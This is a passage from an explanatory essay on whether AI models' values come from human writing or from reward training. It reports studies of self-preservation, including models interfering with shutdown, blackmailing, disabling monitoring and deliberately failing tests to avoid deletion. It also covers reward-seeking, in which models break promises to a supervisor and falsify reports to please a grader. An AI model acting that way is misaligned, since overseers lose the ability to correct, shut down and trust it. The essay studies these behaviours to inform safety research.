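Choosing the neutral option doesn't prove that GPT-4o had no leaning. Khan and colleagues also found that it favoured some countries when they removed that option. A prejudiced person might also tick "no preference" if the form allowed it. The forced choice shows a leaning that the model doesn't express when it can answer neutrally. Neither kind of answer shows what the model would do if it were distributing medicine.

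The ten-to-one figure may also make a weak preference look strong. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the value of *N* lives is *a* × ln *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* estimated separately for each country. Suppose *a* is 0.1 for both countries and *b* is 0.23 higher for Japan. The model would then value one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, because 0.1 × ln 10 is about 0.23. But if the combined spread is 1, it would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. A slight bias can therefore produce a large exchange rate when the value a model assigns to lives rises slowly with their number.

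Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that models reproduce some human values less accurately than their fluency implies. When the researchers told models to answer as people from particular countries would, the gap between the models' answers and people's answers was 1.9 to 6.1 times the gap between different countries' answers. Earlier work had found that models tend to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The ultimatum games showed how much such societies can differ from others, so a model that learns fairness from the web probably learns one local version of it.

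### Emotions without a body

Panksepp traced emotions to circuits deep in the mammalian brain, which a language model lacks. Sofroniew and colleagues looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something that might serve a similar function. They had the model write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a pattern for "afraid", another for "blissful", and so on.

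These patterns respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The strength of the patterns changed when only the dose was varied in a user's sentence about taking a painkiller.

The patterns also affect what the model says it prefers. The researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored far higher than helping to defraud elderly people. They then strengthened a pattern while the model processed the descriptions of half the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against an equal rival would now win 77% or 15% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues report that such patterns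 also influence how often the model flatters, cheats or resorts to blackmail.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a cruder version of the same intervention. Pushing a model towards joy produced fluent, cheerful text, while pushing it towards anger produced mostly garbled profanity. Three raters who didn't know which text was which all recognised the change towards joy.

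*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model can learn the relations between fear, anger, joy and shame from human writing without having emotions of its own. Strengthening an emotion-related pattern inside the model doesn't refute this, because the model uses the same patterns to predict what fictional characters will do. Better evidence that a model has its own emotions would be an internal state that followed the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts could not fully explain.

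Sofroniew and colleagues accept much of this. They don't claim that the model feels anything, and they found no lasting mood in its activity. The patterns follow the emotion relevant to the current words, though the model can look back at earlier ones. In the preference experiment, strengthening the "hostile" pattern may have made an activity sound nasty without putting the model in a hostile state.

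Barrett's theory holds that people build their emotions partly from learned concepts. A language model has at least those concepts, and the experiments suggest that concepts alone can shift choices. But a pattern in a model's choices counts as a value only if it persists when the subject changes.

### Fear of death without hunger

People write about food constantly, yet assistants rarely complain of hunger outside role-play, which suggests that models don't simply copy human wants. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also represent hunger and tiredness but don't apply them to the Assistant. This separation isn't perfect, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Some models do, however, object to being shut down, and some have tried to prevent it.

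Heylighen traces both hunger and the avoidance of death to having a fragile body. A language model has no such body, so biology can't explain why it would fear shutdown but not feel hunger. But people have written many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and very few about computers that get hungry. A model that has learned to play an AI would copy the fears that writers give to AIs. Its fear of shutdown would then be fully contingent, because a different literature would have produced a different Assistant.

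It may also matter that shutdown resembles death, whereas nothing in an assistant's situation closely resembles an empty stomach. A model could then apply the human fear of death to shutdown even if it had never read a story about robots. Later training for honesty may discourage claims of hunger more than stated wishes to keep running, because hunger claims are plainly false, while the wishes are harder to call false.

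Finally, shutdown stops an assistant from finishing its work and a missed meal doesn't, so a model with a goal has a reason to care about shutdown but not about meals. The blackmailing model, for example, gave its goal of continuing to serve American interests as its reason and did not mention dread.

These explanations make different predictions. If stories about AI are the cause, removing them from the training data should weaken a model's fear of shutdown without affecting its understanding of human fears. If the model is carrying over the human fear of death, the fear should remain after those stories are removed, and might appear even in a model trained only on text from before anyone imagined thinking machines. If the model objects to shutdown only because it would leave a task unfinished, the objection should disappear once another system can finish the task. A model controlling a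 robot with a nearly empty battery would also be a useful case, because it would have a need something like hunger to describe.

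## What training by reward adds

Reinforcement learning could give a model preferences that it didn't get from human writing. A model might come to want approval from whatever scores its work, since approval means a high score on every task. It might also come to resist shutdown, since a model that is shut down early can't finish its task. Researchers have tested models for both tendencies.

### Pleasing the grader

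During reinforcement learning, a program or another model, called the grader, scores each attempt. Suppose a developer wants working code and the grader runs tests on it. A model whose goal is working code and a model whose only goal is to pass the tests will usually write the same program. But if the expected answer in one test is wrong, the first model will fail that test, while the second will give the wrong answer to pass it.

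Shard theory allows for a model that cares about its grader, even though Ana came to value Ben and not the reward signal. Ana knew nothing about her smile circuit, but a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how developers train language models, so it can think about its grader while it works. If such thoughts lead to higher scores, training will strengthen them, just as reward strengthened Ana's thoughts about Ben.

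*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model may value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining. The definition covers both because they look the same as long as a grader is present.

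Models often recognise that they are being tested when researchers simply tell them what their grader likes and check whether they comply. One model wrote that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and research papers. These documents described various parties' preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

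Their first attempts failed because a model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code may use them on the assumption that users like them too. They solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader wants double quotes and users want single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The difference between the copies shows whose side the model takes:

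```
gap = logit R₁ − logit R₂          logit R = ln[ R / (1 − R) ]

R₁ = rate of double quotes when the grader wants them and users don't
R₂ = rate of double quotes when users want them and the grader doesn't
```

If the copies use double quotes 80% and 50% of the time, the gap is about 1.4. A positive gap means the model leans toward the grader's preference. The gap is calculated with logarithms because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.

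To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users still appeared to favour the grader slightly on three of four tests. The researchers think this training was too weak to overcome the original model's tendency to favour the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for measuring how a model changes than for identifying whom it ultimately serves.

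### A promise to a supervisor

The main experiment used four saved versions of a model from the reinforcement learning run in which OpenAI developed the abilities of o3, one of its reasoning models. None had received safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of parties, three features of coding style and both directions.

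Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against every other party. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to the documents. The tendency to side with the grader clearly increased on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the increase was smaller and less certain on the other two.

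The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Saved version | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

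Swapping what the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version, but multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so the 87% was not new behavior. The 9% is more striking, because a model that usually broke its promise usually kept it once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

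Training that rewards cheating appears to have the same effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks in which they learned to cheat the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's coding style shifted towards whatever the grader liked. The shift rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the models had probably learned something broader than a few ways to cheat.

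The early and late versions of o3 had the same pretraining, so human text can't explain why one followed the grader more than the other. But the idea of pleasing an examiner is common in human writing, and the early version already showed some tendency to do it. Reward may have strengthened something the model first learned from people.

We also don't know how general the effect is. The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that the effect did not replicate in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Højmark and colleagues had already warned that a null result on a new model could just mean that the documents didn't work well, since they had to revise theirs many times. The warning is fair, but they could use it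 to dismiss any failed replication. The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

### Why variety might matter

Biologists use the Price equation to work out why the average of some trait changes from one generation to the next. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, with a model's attempts at a task in place of animals:

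```
change in average z  =  Cov(w, z) / W  +  E(w × Δz) / W

z  = how strongly an attempt shows the trait
w  = how strongly training favours that attempt     W = average of w
Δz = how far the trait changes in passing from an attempt to its successors
```

The term with the covariance, Cov, measures selection. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. If training copied attempts in proportion to their success and nothing else changed, the share that involve the grader would rise to 0.12 / 0.44, or about 27%. (Real training adjusts the network's numbers instead of copying attempts, but the arithmetic is similar.)

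Reward can reinforce a model's habit of thinking about its grader even if the habit doesn't help it succeed. The model might think about its grader mostly when it is also checking its work, with only the checking improving the results. Thinking about the grader would then be a by-product, like the spandrels of St Mark's.

An experiment tested the equation by training a model on school mathematics problems for 20 steps while tracking features of its internal activity. The part of the network that produced these features was held fixed, which removed the equation's other term and left only selection. The equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but not reliably with the size. Because the features had no labels, the experiment tests whether the equation describes the changes correctly,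 but doesn't show whether any particular value would spread.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research and collaborators, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward.

An invented example shows why training on varied tasks can favor a general habit over a narrow trick. Suppose a trick that works on only one kind of task starts with 1,000 times as much weight as a general habit of working out what the grader wants. Each round of training multiplies the weight of any strategy that works on that round's task by 1.01. After 1,000 rounds on the trick's own kind of task, both have grown equally, so the trick still has 1,000 times the weight. If the 1,000 rounds are split equally among 50 kinds of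 task, the trick works in only 20 rounds and grows by a factor of 1.2. The general habit works in every round and grows by a factor of about 21,000, so it ends with roughly 17 times the trick's weight.

*Physics of RL* arrived at the same hypothesis with a simple mathematical model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The boundary at which it becomes dominant is roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor each time.

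But doing what the user asked also works on nearly every task, so variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks but not over honest work. Reward-seeking can outscore honest work when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader is wrong on 2% of tasks, a model that can predict the grader's mistakes may score up to two percentage points higher than one that does the job properly, though a model that guesses wrongly about its grader could lose more than that. Whether reward-seeking is convergent therefore depends on at least three conditions: varied tasks, graders that make mistakes, and a learner that understands it has a grader.

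### Instructions to stop

Persistence helps with almost any task, so reward may also encourage models to resist shutdown. In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Chin reports that o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs with no instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with that instruction.

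Palisade suggested that models might resist shutdown because of reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, which rewards correct answers and may inadvertently reward getting past whatever prevents them. A model would then have an instrumental reason to keep running, which it could have learned as a habit or could work out on the spot. The theorem of Turner and colleagues gives a more abstract version of this argument. The model might instead be imitating people who fear death or fictional computers that refuse to be switched off, or it might have misunderstood what its user wanted. If a user asks it to solve several problems and it then learns that it will be shut down before the last one, it may be unclear whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown matters more.

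The fall from 79 runs to 7 suggests that much of o3's resistance was a misunderstanding. In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation by stating explicitly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, and the models they tested complied. A strong survival drive would still have given those models a reason to resist, so their compliance is good evidence against one. It doesn't rule out a weak drive, which a stronger tendency to follow clear instructions could override.

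Misunderstanding can't explain every case. In October 2025 Palisade strengthened its wording to say that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Resistance fell but persisted in most of the models, and Grok 4 interfered with shutdown about 90% of the time. Grok 4 may just have been bad at following this kind of instruction, but it is hard to attribute its interference to unclear wording.

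An older test by Apollo Research supports the instrumental explanation. OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs when it was strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and in less than 1% without that instruction. We would expect this if the model protected itself in order to achieve the goal, although a forceful instruction may also imply that the user wants ruthlessness.

Models resisted shutdown more often when Palisade told them that they would never run again. That is harder to explain as an attempt to finish the job, because the mathematics problems remain unsolved whether or not the shutdown is permanent. It fits better with the idea that models apply the human fear of death to themselves.

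### Fifteen models with a decision to make

Palisade's models worked alone on one kind of task. *SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of situations with a simulated person involved. In one scenario, an AI agent at a hospital pharmacy finds a fault in its own dose checks. It should report the fault, but it learns from its tools that the report will lead to its deactivation. The person then leaves the decision to the agent and says nothing more.

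Zhang and colleagues ran 15 models from six developers through 142 such scenarios, in 6,944 episodes. A language model judged how each agent behaved, and fixed rules checked whether the necessary step had happened. They counted any attempt to prevent, delay or reverse the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining as self-preservation, whatever its cause. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes, and in 70% of those the necessary step never happened.

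The definition is broad and includes some mild cases. It counts an agent that protested and then complied, and also one that handed the decision back to the person, which could be quite sensible when the decision concerns the agent itself. Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back in 43% of its self-preservation cases. Leaving those out would lower its overall rate from 61% to about 35%.

To find out what caused the behaviour, the researchers took 12 scenarios with every pressure towards self-preservation set high, then lowered one pressure at a time. The table gives the approximate share of all episodes in which an agent showed self-preservation and blocked the outcome. The last two columns give the share in which it justified its self-preservation by its own fate or by its task, whether or not it blocked anything.

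| Change to the scenario | Blocked the outcome | Cited its own fate | Cited its task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction instead of deletion | 12% | 3% | 12% |
| Others can cover the agent's work | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| The person asks for each check in turn | 17% | 10% | 6% |
| The person puts the people at risk first | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| The description exaggerates the consequences | 18% | 9% | 8% |
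| A better successor is ready | 19% | 9% | 9% |
| An outside reviewer will read the full log | 20% | 10% | 9% |

The last two changes in blocking are small enough to be chance. The others are unlikely to be.

In all these scenarios, the agent had to carry out the step itself, so an agent that forgot or ended the conversation too soon could look as if it were protecting itself. The researchers also tried a version in which the step would happen automatically unless the agent stopped it. Agents objected more often in this version, but they blocked the outcome in about 16% of episodes, down from 24%. Incompetence may explain some of the original 24%, but it can't easily explain why an agent would cancel a step that was already scheduled.

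### Testing the explanations

An agent with only an instrumental reason to continue should be willing to stop when someone else can do the work, and the results partly support this. When others could cover the work, agents cited the task half as often and blocked the outcome a third less often, but they cited their own fate just as often. A better successor should also have made them more willing to be replaced, but it had no clear effect.

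Blocking fell from 24% to 12% when agents faced restriction instead of deletion. Almost all of the change in stated reasons came from agents that cited their own fate, which looks more like a concern with deletion itself than an instrumental reason. A restricted agent can still do some work, so if the reason were instrumental, agents should also have cited the task less often, and they didn't.

Agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, so it helps to compare what they did in nearly identical situations. On a short knowledge test, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their deletion, but in only 5% when the score had no consequences. They also did a labelling job dishonestly 21% of the time when the result would be used to monitor them, compared with 7% when it would be used to monitor another agent or a human employee. Unclear instructions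 are unlikely to explain these differences, because the task was the same in each comparison and only the consequences changed.

Other comparisons show agents protecting something besides themselves. When a coding agent had to delete its own memory, it showed self-preservation in 10% of episodes. It did so in 54% of episodes when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, although telling the person about the notes would have been enough. When agents had to decide which services would survive a budget cut, they protected an ordinary tool at least as often as they protected themselves. Models have also resisted the shutdown of other AI systems.

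Unclear instructions probably contributed. Agents blocked the outcome less often when the person asked for each check in turn or made it clear that the safety of others came first. Both changes mainly reduced the cases in which agents cited their task, where confusion about priorities should matter most. But such confusion gives an agent no reason to fear deletion more than restriction.

Imitation best explains a fear of shutdown, since people write about death as far worse than confinement. But agents acting out a science fiction plot might be expected to respond to drama, and exaggerating the consequences made them block the outcome slightly less often. The exaggerated harm may have given them a better reason to comply. Such plots also tend to be about shutdown, yet agents that had to accept shutdown showed only an average rate of self-preservation. The rate was highest, at 69%, when agents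 had to give up access or computing power. This fits the films less well than it fits Bostrom's prediction that agents will want resources, though the rate comes from only a few scenarios.

The written reasoning of three models suggests that they had different motives. The model gpt-oss-120b often reasoned mainly about its own survival, which it mentioned in 45–67% of episodes under most conditions but in only 4% when it faced restriction instead of deletion. In 35 episodes of self-preservation, its reasoning was mainly about survival, but it told the person so in only 17 of them. Kimi K3 mostly reasoned about the users who depended on it. Qwen3.8-27B kept returning to its assigned goal and often planned to hide what it was doing. Zhang and colleagues think this looks more like playing a role than protecting itself.

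Wanting the grader's approval could also affect these results, because a model might behave better when it suspects a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. But in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B described nearly every episode as a test and still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of episodes, respectively. Where the researchers told agents they were being evaluated, the rate fell only from 68% to 60%. The prospect of an outside reviewer made no clear difference. Approval-seeking doesn't seem to explain much here, though a reviewer who reads a log may not affect a model the way a grader does.

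### From 4% to 64%

The largest differences in the study were between models. Gemini 4 Argon showed self-preservation in 4% of episodes and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 64%. Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates and Claude Opus 5.5 one of the lowest, although the same company made both.

None of the three explanations predicts such a spread by itself. Every agent had a goal that deactivation would interrupt, so if having a goal were enough, they should all have resisted. All the models were presumably trained on a great deal of text about death and rebellious computers. They also received the same instructions, although some may have understood them better than others. Something else must determine whether a model acts on whatever reason it has to protect itself, and the most likely candidate is how its developers trained it after pretraining. Capability could also matter, but the recent Claude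 Haiku 5.5 had a much higher rate of self-preservation than the far older gpt-4o-mini, so greater capability doesn't reliably reduce it.

Models also responded differently to the same change. Claude Haiku 5.5 blocked the outcome 39 percentage points less often when it faced restriction instead of deletion. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed whichever pressure the researchers lowered, and it blocked the outcome in nearly nine out of ten of its self-preservation cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 seems to have been reacting to the threat of deletion. Gemini 3.1 Pro's behaviour is closer to a lasting preference, because it persisted when the circumstances changed. However, the 12 scenarios in which the researchers varied the pressures all had much the same plot.

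Such large differences between models make it unlikely that self-preservation is an inevitable result of having goals and learning from human text. But the differences don't show that reward created it, because Zhang and colleagues tested finished models that had each gone through several kinds of training. Reward could have taught Gemini 3.1 Pro to protect itself or taught Gemini 4 Argon not to.

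## Experiments that would separate the two origins

Testing more finished models would do little to separate the effects of human text and reward, because they have all learned from both and their training text is much the same.

### Models as relatives

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out that modern language models are closely related because they were all trained on the web, directly or through other models' output. If models from six companies all object to being shut down, their agreement may have only one origin, like a trait shared by six mammals.

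*Computational Typology* (2025) explains that two languages may share a feature because they inherited it from a common ancestor or picked it up from each other, so they don't count as independent samples. Researchers who compare societies or languages call this Galton's problem. Language models can also inherit features when developers build on an existing model, and pick them up when one model learns from another's answers.

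Shared mistakes are a good sign that two models are related, since unrelated models can both be right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

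Language models may make the same errors because their training text overlaps, but also because some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and suggests that similar network designs and similar training on human ratings may contribute to them.

*PhyloLM* (2024) draws family trees of models using a method borrowed from genetics. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) explains that the method treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of a model's reply as its variant of that gene. Most of the trees group models by maker, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon, which come from different organisations, are mixed together. Each learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web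 pages.

A large sample of related models can be only as informative as a few unrelated ones. If every pair among *n* models has a correlation of *r*, their average is only as informative as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) unrelated models. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) tested 106 models and reports that the advanced ones share a core of values. If the correlation were 0.5 (an invented figure), 106 models would be about as informative as two unrelated ones.

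### Four groups of models

A better experiment would train four groups of models from scratch. Half the models would train on text that includes the relevant human writing, and the other half on text without it. Some models in each half would then go through reward training on tasks where the value helps. For resistance to shutdown, the relevant writing would be anything about people, animals or machines that want to go on existing, and the tasks would be long ones with occasional interruptions. The table shows how often each group should resist shutdown under each explanation.

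| Explanation | Neither | Text only | Reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often |
| Optimisation | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Often |
| Mixture, in which each adds something | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Often |
| Mixture, in which reward strengthens what text supplied | Rarely | Sometimes | Rarely | Often |

Finished commercial models all belong in the last column, where every explanation predicts the same thing. The "reward only" column is the most informative.

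In the bottom row, a model tries resistance only if it has read about it, and reward can strengthen resistance only if the model sometimes tries it. It would then make no sense to ask what percentage of the value came from text or from reward, since neither would have produced much without the other.

All four groups need the same brief training in how to hold a conversation, because a model straight out of pretraining just continues whatever text it sees. The reward has to come from a program that checks results, because a reward model, which is a language model adapted to score answers, would bring the influence of human text back into the groups that were supposed to lack it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models and found that they inherit values from the models they are built on.

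Each group also needs several models that start from different random numbers, so that one odd training run doesn't decide the result. Tice and colleagues trained four models on different amounts of writing about AI, and each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. At that rate, training five models with the relevant text and five without would take about 200,000 hours. Copies of those ten could then go through the reward training.

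The hardest part is removing the text from the training data. Almost every novel, biography and medical leaflet assumes that people want to stay alive, so a model trained on none of it might hardly understand language. Researchers could more easily remove a narrower subject, such as machines that resist being switched off, but then they would be testing a narrower explanation.

### How much one result should change our minds

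Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that before the experiment a researcher gives the human data explanation a probability of 40%, and optimisation and a mixture of the two 30% each. The models with reward but no relevant text then resist shutdown clearly more often than the models with neither. This result had an 80% chance of happening if optimisation is the explanation, but only a 10% chance if human data is, which allows for some relevant text slipping past the filter.

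| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of this result | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | 40% | 10% | 0.04 | 10% |
| Optimisation | 30% | 80% | 0.24 | 60% |
| Mixture | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 30% |

The last column shows each product divided by the sum of the products, 0.40. The result doubles the researcher's confidence in optimisation but leaves a 40% chance that human text played some part. If the reward-only models had not resisted more often, the same method would give 60% for human data, 10% for optimisation and 30% for a mixture.

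Much depends on how leaky the filter was. If it leaked so much that the result had a 40% chance under the human-data explanation, the probability of the optimisation explanation would rise only to 46%, and that of the human-data explanation would still be 31%. Repeating the experiment with the same filter wouldn't help much, because the same leak could produce the same result every time.

Suppose the researcher instead learns that one more commercial chatbot resists shutdown. If that was 90% likely under all three explanations, the explanations' probabilities would not change.

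### A model from 1930

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, but parts of it are possible with existing models. Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter language model released in April 2026, on English text published before 1931. They also trained a modern counterpart on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computing, and offer it for controlled comparisons on the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm.

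Talkie's training text contains almost nothing about computers or chatbots, but presumably plenty about shipwrecks, deathbeds and condemned prisoners, so it could help test whether models object to shutdown because they copy the fears that writers give to AIs. If Talkie and its twin had the same further training, and Talkie objected as often as its twin when someone explained its situation, modern writing about AI would be a poor explanation. But that result wouldn't favour optimisation as the explanation, because Talkie could be applying the human fear of death to itself. Its training text may also include rebellious machines, since Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, appeared in English in 1923.

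No one appears to have published a test of whether Talkie, or any other model trained on old text, resists shutdown. The closest thing to a test of Talkie's values is in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), which studied how a conversation with Talkie changes people's view of the past. The study had Talkie and GPT-5.5 complete 12 sentences on moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support the household. The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. For example, Talkie called spanking a misbehaving child justifiable and marriage between people of different races "unsuccessful".

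The data explanation predicts this result for values on which public opinion has changed. But the comparison exaggerates the difference, because Yakura and colleagues chose contested questions, some of them because public opinion had moved so far. GPT-5.5 also declined to take a side in 94 of 300 early attempts, so they made it choose. The two models differ greatly in size and training too, and Yakura and colleagues suggest using the modern twin in future.

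Even the twin is an imperfect comparison. Talkie learned from scanned text full of errors, and Levine and colleagues found that models learn only about 70% as efficiently from the output of ordinary scanning software, even after simple cleaning, as from text that people have typed out. Talkie does worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 only halves the gap. Old books and the modern web also differ in many ways besides their content about AI. If the twin resisted shutdown more often, any of these differences might be the reason.

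Another problem is that modern models helped train the chat version of Talkie. Levine and colleagues began its chat training with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and finished with conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version trained this way answered in the style of internet lists. If a modern judge can pass on that style, it might also pass on an attitude to shutdown. The twin has had no chat training, so researchers would have to start from the two pretrained models and train both in the same way.

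Some later history also got through the filter, so Talkie knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its abilities are also limited. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that the chat version seems to struggle even with questions that ask it to fill in missing text. If it accepted shutdown calmly, it might have misunderstood what was about to happen.

TypewriterLM, another old-text model, avoids some of these problems. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learned to converse from answers made up almost entirely of words from their old source documents. Modern models helped write the questions and pick the examples, but they never scored TypewriterLM's own answers during training. It has had no reward training, so it would suit the "text only" group. But it is weaker than Talkie, scoring 43% on an easy science test compared with Talkie's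 56%.

*Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model trained on Classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840. A value shared by this model and Talkie would be more informative than one shared by two modern chatbots, because the training texts of Talkie and the Chinese model come from largely separate literary traditions, though both sets of texts are still records of human life.

Asking a modern model to pretend that it knows nothing after 1913 doesn't work well, although it would be much easier. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue in the same style. A program that estimates when a text was written mostly dated the results to the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o was given 20 examples. Asking a model to ignore its training data about AI would probably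 work no better.

### Agents with no human text

The closest matches for the "reward only" column are agents that learn only from reward, such as the game players that learned to cooperate with varied partners and the maze agent that kept collecting useless keys. Such experiments can show that optimisation is enough to produce a tendency under known conditions, but not that it produced the same tendency in a language model, which could have copied it from people.

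*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the theories behind instrumental convergence mainly concern agents trained by reinforcement learning, so it is natural to test the theories on these agents. Suppose an agent has to carry boxes across a simulated warehouse, and a guard sometimes switches it off before it finishes. If a lever disables the switch, the agent will probably learn to pull the lever, because doing so leads to reward. This behavior would be unsurprising, and it might be only a habit.

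A more informative test would keep the switch out of training. The agent would learn to deal with locked doors and flat batteries, and to work out what unfamiliar levers do. It would meet the guard and the switch only after training. If it disabled the switch before anyone had switched it off, it must have generalised from other obstacles or worked out that being off would stop it from finishing. Either would support the idea that having a goal can be enough to make an agent resist being switched off.

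If the agent did nothing, it might just be too simple to understand what the switch did. And although it would have seen no human text, people would still have designed the warehouse, the lever and the reward.

### Tracing an answer to its sources

Another approach starts from something a model has written and looks for the documents responsible. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how much more or less likely an answer would become if a particular document carried slightly more weight in training. Retraining the model for every document would take far too long, so they used an approximation:

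```
influence of document z on an answer  ≈  − ∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇f    = how the answer's log-probability changes with each number in the network
∇L(z) = how the model's error on document z changes with each number
H     = how sharply the total training error curves around the trained network
```

They applied it to an AI assistant that, when asked to consent to being shut down, replied that it would prefer to go on existing and learning. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage they found was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why its crew has to leave. The second was a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert. In a much smaller model, the top passages, including one about Anglican churches in colonial America, only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the answer.

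This suggests that both science fiction and ordinary human stories about survival contributed. But Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the training text, and the influence they measured was spread over many passages. They also analysed only the pretrained model, although the assistant had been through further training, so they could have found causes in human text but not in reward.

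*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* points out a more general limit of ranking documents by their influence on an answer. Some document will always rank first, and there will usually be others that push the answer the other way. The ranking doesn't explain why those had less effect.

Retraining is a stronger check. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that had learned to give subtly harmful advice on one subject and then behaved badly on others. They identified patterns of internal activity that caused this. Strengthening one of these patterns made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for those that activated the patterns most strongly and found many stories about villains and domination.

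But training models on these documents did not reliably produce the bad behaviour. Training them on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A document can therefore be closely linked to a trait without being enough to produce it. This doesn't entirely rule out the villains as a cause, because a few documents added to a finished model may have less effect than thousands spread through its pretraining.

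### Watching a value appear

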